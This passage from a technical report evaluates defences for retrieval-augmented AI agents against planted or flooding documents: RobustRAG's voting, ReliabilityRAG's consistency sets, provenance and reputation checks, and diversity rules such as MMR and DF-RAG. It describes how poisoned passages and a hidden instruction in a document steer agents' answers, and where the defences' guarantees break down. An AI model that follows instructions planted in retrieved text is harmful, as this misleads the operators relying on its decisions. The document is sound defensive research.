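A different approach is to limit the effect of planted passages that get through. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced RobustRAG, which splits the retrieved passages into separate groups, has the model answer from each group alone, and combines the answers. A planted passage can then corrupt only its own group's answer.

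When an agent must choose among fixed options, RobustRAG answers from each passage separately and takes a majority vote. Suppose the agent has ten passages about office policy, at most one of them planted. If the nine genuine passages produce five votes for hybrid work, three for the office and one for remote work, the planted passage can raise the office to four at most, so hybrid work wins whatever that passage contains. In general, planted passages cannot change the result if the winner's lead among the genuine passages is larger than the number of planted ones.

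Free-text answers are harder to count. One version of RobustRAG extracts the keywords from each answer, keeps those that appear in enough answers, and has the model write a final answer from those keywords alone. Another adds up the probabilities of each possible next word across the separate groups. The table shows results for Llama 2 7B with ten passages, using majority voting for the multiple-choice questions and keywords for the rest.

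| Task | No defence, no attack | RobustRAG, no attack | Guaranteed with one planted passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions | 79% | 78% | 69% |
| Short answers on recent news | 61% | 64% | 34% |
| Short answers to Google queries | 57% | 56% | 31% |
| Biographies, score out of 100 | 72 | 62 | 46 |

The last column is a lower bound that holds against any attacker, even one who knows exactly how the defence works. For 69% of the multiple-choice questions, no text in the planted passage could make the final answer wrong. The bound falls as more passages are planted, reaching zero when five of the ten are planted. Xiang and colleagues note that no method can reliably recover the right answer from the passages alone unless the useful genuine ones outnumber the malicious ones. RobustRAG lost little accuracy on short answers but more on biographies, where keywords leave out a lot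 of information. With a different model, Mistral 7B, it took 1.2 to 3.7 times as long as ordinary RAG.

Shen and colleagues' method, ReliabilityRAG, keeps whole documents. The model answers from each document separately, and a smaller model checks every pair of answers for contradictions. The system then selects the largest set of documents whose answers do not contradict each other, breaking ties in favour of higher-ranked documents. The model writes its final answer from that set. If seven of ten documents agree on a company's staff turnover and three planted ones give a different figure, the system selects the seven.

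With a perfect contradiction detector, this removes every planted document and keeps every genuine one as long as fewer than half are planted. With an imperfect detector, the guarantee covers cases where up to one-fifth of the documents are planted, and the chance of error shrinks exponentially as the number of documents grows. That guarantee also requires an accurate detector. With 16 genuine documents and four planted ones, under one choice of the constants in the proof, the detector must report false contradictions between fewer than 1.6% of genuine pairs and miss fewer than about 25% of the contradictions between genuine and planted documents. The proof also assumes that the detector's errors are independent, which is doubtful when one author has written all the planted documents. But in simulations with 5% false contradictions and 20% or 40% missed ones, the practical limit was higher,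 at about three planted documents out of ten or seven out of 20.

In Shen and colleagues' own tests, ReliabilityRAG barely reduced accuracy when there was no attack. With GPT-4o-mini on Natural Questions, its accuracy was 66.0%, compared with 66.6% for ordinary RAG. When one document contained a hidden instruction, its accuracy was 59.6% if that document ranked first and 65.4% if it ranked tenth. With no defence, accuracy was 31.2% and 41.0%, respectively.

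For longer lists, the method draws 20 pairs of documents at random, giving more weight to higher-ranked ones, and then looks for a consistent set of answers. With 50 documents, the top one carries about 10% of the weight and the last about 0.06%. In a test with Mistral 7B, a planted document reached the final set for 61% of the questions when it ranked first and for 0.8% when it ranked last. The method is therefore poorly suited to defending against a flooding author, whose articles usually rank near the top.

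Gao and colleagues compared these methods under a heavier attack, with five planted documents per question. The table gives their results on Natural Questions with Qwen 2.5 7B and the Contriever retriever.

| Defence | Accuracy without an attack | Attack success | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77% | 89% | 34% |
| RobustRAG | 62% | 62% | 42% |
| ReliabilityRAG | 54% | 70% | 53% |
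| BiRD | 62% | 16% | 62% |

(The last two columns can add up to more than 100% because one response may contain both the right and the wrong answer.)

ReliabilityRAG did much worse here than in its designers' tests. Five planted documents are more than a fifth of any list shorter than 25, so the attack may have exceeded the bound for an imperfect detector. When Shen and colleagues planted several documents, they placed them at the bottom of the list, whereas Gao and colleagues' planted documents tended to rank near the top. The models and the scoring differed too. BiRD's designers measured its advantage themselves and did not test an attacker who adapts to it. BiRD also lowered accuracy by 15 percentage points when there was no attack.

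### Guarantees on contested questions

Xiang and colleagues measure their guarantee against a reference answer, which the office question lacks. The winning option's lead in the majority vote still shows whether a few planted passages could change the recommendation, whichever option is right. An operator could report that hybrid work would have won even if any one passage had been planted.

However, this guarantee conflicts with a viewpoint quota. When the model reads a single article on a contested question, it usually takes that article's side, so the vote mostly counts how many articles each side has. If a quota gives two places to articles favoring office work, two to articles favoring remote work and one to a neutral article, neither side has a lead and one planted passage can decide the result. A one-sided list gives one side a large lead, so its result looks very stable. The vote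 can therefore protect a recommendation from a few planted passages, but it cannot show that the list was fair.

Keyword aggregation has a related problem. With ten answers and the settings Xiang and colleagues used for short answers, it drops any keyword that appears in only one answer. If only one article mentions that staff with disabilities find commuting difficult, the final answer will probably leave this out, however important it is.

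ReliabilityRAG can make a contested list more one-sided even without a manipulator. Suppose six of ten genuine articles favour the office and four favour remote work, and the detector marks their recommendations as contradictory. The largest consistent set is the six office articles, so the agent reads none of the remote-work articles. With five articles on each side, which side remains depends on the ranking. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that the method assumes a consistent majority and favours the top-ranked view when several valid ones exist. They suggest looking for several large consistent sets and summarising each. That would suit the office question better, but a manipulator could again invent a viewpoint and supply enough articles to form a set for it.

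An agent could use these methods for the factual parts of a decision, such as the company's staff turnover, and a quota for the arguments about what to do. The guarantees would then cover the facts but not the balance of the arguments.

### Making a source expensive to fake

A source cap offers little protection if new sources are easy to create, so an operator can strengthen it by counting something harder to create than a website. For example, the operator could verify publishers' identities and apply the cap to owners. With a cap of two places per owner, five property blogs belonging to one company would share two places instead of taking ten. But verifying that a publisher exists doesn't show that it is independent. A manipulator could register several companies or pay existing organisations to publish its articles, so the operator would also need information about ownership and funding.

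Considering source reputation slows a manipulator down, because a new website can imitate the style of a research institute in an afternoon but cannot quickly acquire links from trusted sites or a record of cited work. Shen and colleagues point to TrustRank, an older method for fighting web spam, which starts from a small set of pages that people have checked and spreads trust along the links from them. Pages far from any trusted one rank much lower. For academic papers, Shen and colleagues suggest using citations, the author's reputation and the place of publication.

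Researchers disagree about whether search rank is evidence of reputation. Shen and colleagues use it because search engines have fought attempts to manipulate their results for more than two decades. Xiang and colleagues refuse to rely on rank or timestamps because attackers can influence both. The answer depends largely on who the manipulator is. Rank may be informative about a source when the search engine is honest, but a hostile selector can give any source any rank.

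A provenance record shows who published a document and what it drew on. If a publisher signs its articles digitally, the operator can check the signature without trusting the selector, so the selector cannot pass off one firm's article as another's. A record of the original report would also let the operator count ten rewritten versions as one source without detecting the rewording. A dishonest publisher or author can still leave a common origin out of the record. Provenance works best if documents without a record get less space.

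All of these measures favour established organisations. A disability group founded last year has few links and no citations, and a whistleblower may have good reason to stay anonymous. Excluding such sources would make the list harder to manipulate but also more conventional. A compromise is to cap the total number of places they can take, for example at two out of ten. A manipulator with unlimited new names would then get two places instead of ten, and a new organisation would still have a chance to appear. However, it would compete for those two places with every name the manipulator invents, so drawing articles or names at random would again favour whoever has the most.

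## What diversity costs in relevance

Whenever a diversity rule selects a lower-ranked passage, it displaces a higher-ranked one. This can help when someone has manipulated the ranking. But most requests probably involve no manipulation, and the agent still loses the higher-ranked passages.

### Why a cost is expected, and when it disappears

Ranking by relevance picks the highest-scoring passages, so no other list of the same length can have a higher total score. Replacing some of them to add diversity lowers the total by the difference in score between the passages removed and those added. If the candidates are equally relevant, the total stays the same. In the calibration example, swapping one of five office passages for a remote-work passage lowered the total by only about 1%.

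The single-topic news pools that Arat and Sefer used come close to this case. With λ at .7, MMR's top three articles contained almost exactly the same share of the query's words as the top three from BM25, a standard keyword ranking. But they were barely more varied, with an average cosine similarity only about .01 lower. The loss of relevance was small partly because MMR changed the results so little.

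The cost can also depend on how accuracy is measured. When Ziegler and colleagues (2005) made lists of recommended books more varied in *Improving Recommendation Lists Through Topic Diversification*, measured accuracy fell, but readers' satisfaction rose up to a point. Peng, Raghavan and colleagues (2023), in *Reconciling the Accuracy-Diversity Trade-off in Recommendations*, attribute the apparent conflict to standard measures, which give credit for every good item even though people use only a few of the items they are offered.

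The same reasoning applies to an agent that reads two passages to find one fact. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the fact is in the company's legal documents and a 40% chance that it is in its staff surveys. Each passage from the right group has an independent 50% chance of containing the fact.

| Passages read | Expected number containing the fact | Chance that at least one does |
|---|---|---|
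| Two legal | .60 | 45% |
| One legal, one survey | .50 | 50% |

A measure that counts useful passages gives the two legal passages a higher score than the mixed pair, but the agent is more likely to find the fact with the mixed pair.

### Relevance to a person and usefulness to a model

Recall depends on people's judgements of which passages are relevant, and they usually judge each passage separately. Two passages that make the same argument both count, so dropping one lowers recall even though the agent loses little information.

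A passage can also be relevant to the topic and still mislead a model. In *DF-RAG*, Khan, Hong and colleagues (2026) describe a question about a team's score in the second track of a competition. Ordinary retrieval found a passage saying the team had won that track by 5.6%, and the model gave 5.6% as the score. A more varied selection of passages included the actual score, 85.61%.

Diversifying a ranking can bring in passages that are irrelevant to the question. This probably explains why nearly uniform sampling lowered output quality in Kim and Diaz's experiments. So it matters whether the passages a diversity rule swaps in are useful or merely different.

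### Questions with one answer

Diversity helps most clearly when an answer combines facts from passages that don't resemble each other. For example, Khan and colleagues asked a model where the performer of the song "Ruleta" was born. The passages closest to the question covered the song's chart positions and video, and the model answered "Romania" from them. A more varied list included the singer's biography, which names the town, Mangalia.

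DF-RAG uses a variant of MMR that gives each passage c the score

λ × cos(q, c) + (1 − λ) × √(2 − 2 cos(c, m))

Here q is the query and m is the average of the passages already picked. The square root measures the distance between c and m, so the rule rewards distance from the list as a whole, not just from the closest passage in it.

The system chooses λ separately for each question. A language model first breaks the question into steps. The retriever then assembles ten lists of five passages, with λ running from 0.1 to 1, and the model scores each list from 0 to 5 on how well it supports each step. The list with the highest total score goes to the model that writes the answer.

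The table shows results for Llama 3.3 70B with 100-word passages. The scores, out of 100, measure the overlap between the model's answer and the correct one. The first three sets contain multi-step questions.

| Question set | Relevance only | Best single λ for the set | λ chosen by DF-RAG | Best λ for each question, in hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 51.1 | 53.3 | 58.1 | 69.5 |
| MuSiQue | 29.9 | 30.9 | 33.3 | 46.2 |
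| 2WikiMultihopQA | 49.8 | 54.8 | 58.1 | 65.3 |
| MultifieldQA | 47.7 | 48.2 | 48.3 | 54.9 |
| En.QA | 26.3 | 27.6 | 29.3 | 41.3 |

The single λ could not do worse than relevance ranking, because Khan and colleagues chose the best-scoring value on the same questions, and the options included λ = 1, which is relevance ranking. The DF-RAG column is a fairer test because the system set λ without access to the answers. Across two models and three passage lengths, DF-RAG beat relevance ranking in 26 of 30 comparisons, tied in one and lost in three. The average gain was 4.8 points with 100-word passages but only 1.8 with 200 or 300 words, which suggests that repetition is most harmful when space is limited.

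The largest loss was 3.1 points, on MuSiQue. Its questions often have a last step that depends on the answers to earlier ones, so the question gives little sign of what to search for. Variety can also separate facts that belong together. For a question about a film director's birthplace, both lists included a passage naming the director and another naming the village. Relevance ranking happened to put these passages next to each other, and the model connected them. The varied list had an unrelated passage between them, and the model answered that the birthplace was not specified.

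DF-RAG's gains also require about 12 model calls per question. Khan and colleagues tried a faster search over fewer values of λ, using a version that also shows the model its plan. On 2WikiMultihopQA with Llama, the score fell from 55.2 to 50.5, barely above the 49.8 for relevance ranking.

For simple factual claims, however, MMR lowered fact-checking accuracy by about 13 percentage points in Li and colleagues' experiments. A likely reason is that one good passage is often enough to check such a claim, so searching for variety mostly adds irrelevant passages.

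### Contested and open-ended questions

On contested questions, the missing viewpoints are often available but ranked too low. On the BERDS benchmark from *Open-World Evaluation for Retrieving Diverse Perspectives* (Chen and Choi, 2024), a retriever's top five results usually lack at least one perspective. When Chen and Choi pooled the top 100 results from several retrievers, the share of questions with every perspective covered rose to 63% on Wikipedia, 81% on Google results and 89% on Sphere, another document collection.

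MMR recovers only a little of the missing coverage. Cortes-Lemos (2025) reports in the master's thesis *DRAG* that Chen and Choi found MMR improved coverage by 2.6% to 9.5% for half of the combinations of retriever and collection, while precision fell for all of them.

Cortes-Lemos tested an alternative to MMR based on submodular functions, where the reward for adding an item shrinks or stays the same as the list grows. The diversity part of the score, called facility location, adds up each candidate's similarity to the closest passage on the list. In the earlier six-passage example, once slanted A is on the list, slanted B adds only .1 because its similarity to slanted A is already .9, while an ordinary passage adds .5.

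The thesis compares this method with MMR rather than with plain relevance ranking, and measures only retrieval. Cortes-Lemos tested many diversification strengths on 1,000 random subsets of the training questions and kept the strength with the best worst-case F1 score.

| Dataset | F1: MMR → submodular | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| StoryAnalogy | .309 → .359 | .377 → .470 | .261 → .290 |
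| Perspectrum (claims for and against) | .613 → .614 | .580 → .594 | .649 → .635 |
| AmbigQA (ambiguous questions) | .389 → .386 | .431 → .426 | .354 → .353 |

The only large gain was on StoryAnalogy, where the right documents can be very unlike each other. For a story about water entering a dam, one right document is about money entering a bank. On Perspectrum, the dataset closest to the office question, the method found slightly more of the wanted claims but also slightly more unwanted ones. The thesis's results for two other datasets are identical to four decimal places, which looks like a copying error.

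The best diversity weights in the thesis were all below .1, but operators have to tune the weight for each system because its effect depends on how relevance is scaled. For its MMR baseline, the thesis rescales the relevance scores of 512 candidates to add up to 1, so the average score is about .002. Even at λ = .99, a difference of .2 in similarity then counts for as much as a typical passage's entire relevance score. The same λ would hardly affect the six-passage example.

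Varied passages also don't guarantee varied answers. In *DIVERGE*, Hu, Tandon and Arora (2026) asked models for ten answers to each of 200 open-ended questions and scored the results from 0 to 1 on diversity and quality combined. With GPT-5.1 on political and social issues, adding MMR to ordinary retrieval raised the score only from .116 to .172, while their full method reached .651.

DIVERGE has the model review its earlier answers, name a viewpoint they have not covered, and search for evidence on it. An extended version of MMR then penalises passages that resemble evidence from earlier rounds, and two weights set the balance between relevance and diversity. DIVERGE roughly doubled diversity compared with a model answering without retrieval, and lowered quality by less than 2% on average. Across the methods, however, greater diversity tended to go with lower quality. In a sample of 30 weak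 answers from DIVERGE, 40% partly drifted from what the user wanted.

The diversity in this experiment is spread over ten answers. An agent that reads only one of them before acting gets little of the benefit, so DIVERGE is more useful for gathering viewpoints before a decision.

Yang and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on how much balance reduces relevance. They also tested their stance quota and debiasing instruction without an attack, and GPT-5.4 rated the answers from 1 to 5 without knowing which method had produced them.

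| Quality | Relevance ranking | Quota and instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 4.72 | 4.88 |
| Coverage of arguments | 4.00 | 4.51 |
| Support from sources | 4.81 | 4.79 |
| Accuracy of checkable claims | 4.79 | 4.76 |

The small declines in the last two rows could be chance. Two people rated 50 pairs of answers and gave the balanced version higher average scores on all four measures. Some of the gain in coverage may come from the instruction to weigh both sides, since Yang and colleagues did not test the quota without it in this setting. Still, the quota follows the ranking within each side, so it is less likely than MMR to pick a document just because it is different.

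### How common attacks would have to be

The recall figures that Wu and Saxena report make it possible to calculate when MMR pays for itself. Without an attack, MMR lowers Recall@5 from .64 to .34, a loss of .30. With five slanted passages, it raises recall from .06 to .26, a gain of .20. If a is the share of queries under attack, MMR has the higher average recall when

.20 × a > .30 × (1 − a)

which means that a must exceed .30 / (.30 + .20), or 60%. The next table repeats the calculation for the other defences, using the figures for attacks that argue against a proposal.

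| Defence | One slanted passage | Five | Ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMR | never | 60% | 48% |
| SMART | never | 59% | 45% |
| BRRA | never | never | never |
| BiasDef | 67% | 16% | 14% |

BiasDef has much lower thresholds because it loses only 0.08 of recall on clean queries. Even so, 14% would be a very high attack rate for a general search system.

But an average over all queries can be misleading, because a flooding author targets particular questions. Everyone who asks one of them gets tilted results until somebody removes the articles. The attack rate might be one in 10,000 across the whole system but 100% for questions about returning to the office. A rule applied only to the likely targets could therefore pass the threshold easily, even though the same rule applied everywhere would not.

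### The harm of a steered decision

Recall also treats every missing passage as equally harmful. What matters more to an agent's operator is the number of wrong decisions. Suppose an attack changes the agent's decision in 30 of every 100 attacked requests, and a diversity rule reduces this to 18, so it prevents 12 wrong decisions. The rule also causes some wrong decisions in clean requests, by removing useful evidence. It reduces the total number of errors if the attack rate is above

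extra errors per 100 clean requests / (extra errors per 100 clean requests + 12)

| Extra errors per 100 clean requests | Attack rate needed |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.8% |
| 1 | 8% |
| 5 | 29% |
| 13 | 52% |

The last row corresponds roughly to MMR's loss on fact-checking. The first rows seem more realistic for a quota on contested questions, because Yang and colleagues' ratings changed so little. However, Yang and colleagues rated written answers and did not count wrong decisions. A rule that makes steering worse, as MMR did against a single slanted article, is not justified at any attack rate.

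High stakes alone don't lower these thresholds. If a bad decision about office space costs $1 million, it costs that much whether a manipulator steered the agent or a diversity rule removed the best passage. The thresholds fall only if errors caused by manipulation are worse than ordinary ones.

Errors that a manipulator steers an agent into will often do more harm than ordinary ones. Ordinary errors go in different directions, but a manipulator picks the error that suits it, and the same articles can push many companies towards the same mistake. If a steered error does ten times as much harm as an ordinary one, a rule that causes one extra error per 100 clean requests is worthwhile once 0.8% of requests are under attack, compared with 8% if both kinds of error do equal harm.

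### When to diversify

These results favour different defaults for different questions. For a single fact, an operator should rank by relevance and remove only near-exact copies. For a multi-step question, more variety is worth trying even if nobody is attacking, preferably with the amount adjusted to the question. For a contested question, guaranteeing each serious view a place protects the agent and reduces relevance only slightly.

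When the stakes are high, the operator can also avoid most of the loss in relevance by making the list longer. If an agent reads seven passages instead of five, it can keep the five most relevant and use the other two for missing viewpoints. A longer list uses more computing time and context, just as Hou and colleagues' wider product search used about 50% more tokens. The extra passages can still distract the model, and they don't reduce the number of slanted ones.

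Testing the agent first can further limit when diversity is used. Diversifying only the cases flagged by Usman's five-document audit would have avoided the loss of relevance in half of the 18 cases, but left four steerable ones unprotected. An operator might accept that risk for routine choices, but diversify regardless of the audit when a decision is hard to reverse.

A third option is to diversify only when the candidate pool looks suspicious, for instance because its most relevant passages all take the same side. Suppose 1% of requests are under attack, and a detector catches 90% of them but also flags 5% of clean requests. It flags about 6% of all requests, and 15% of those are real attacks:

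(.01 × .90) / (.01 × .90 + .99 × .05) = .15

That is still far below the 60% that MMR needs to improve average recall. It is about equal to BiasDef's threshold and nearly twice the 8% needed for a rule that prevents 12 wrong decisions and causes one. The other 94% of requests keep their original ranking, including the one attack in ten that the detector misses.
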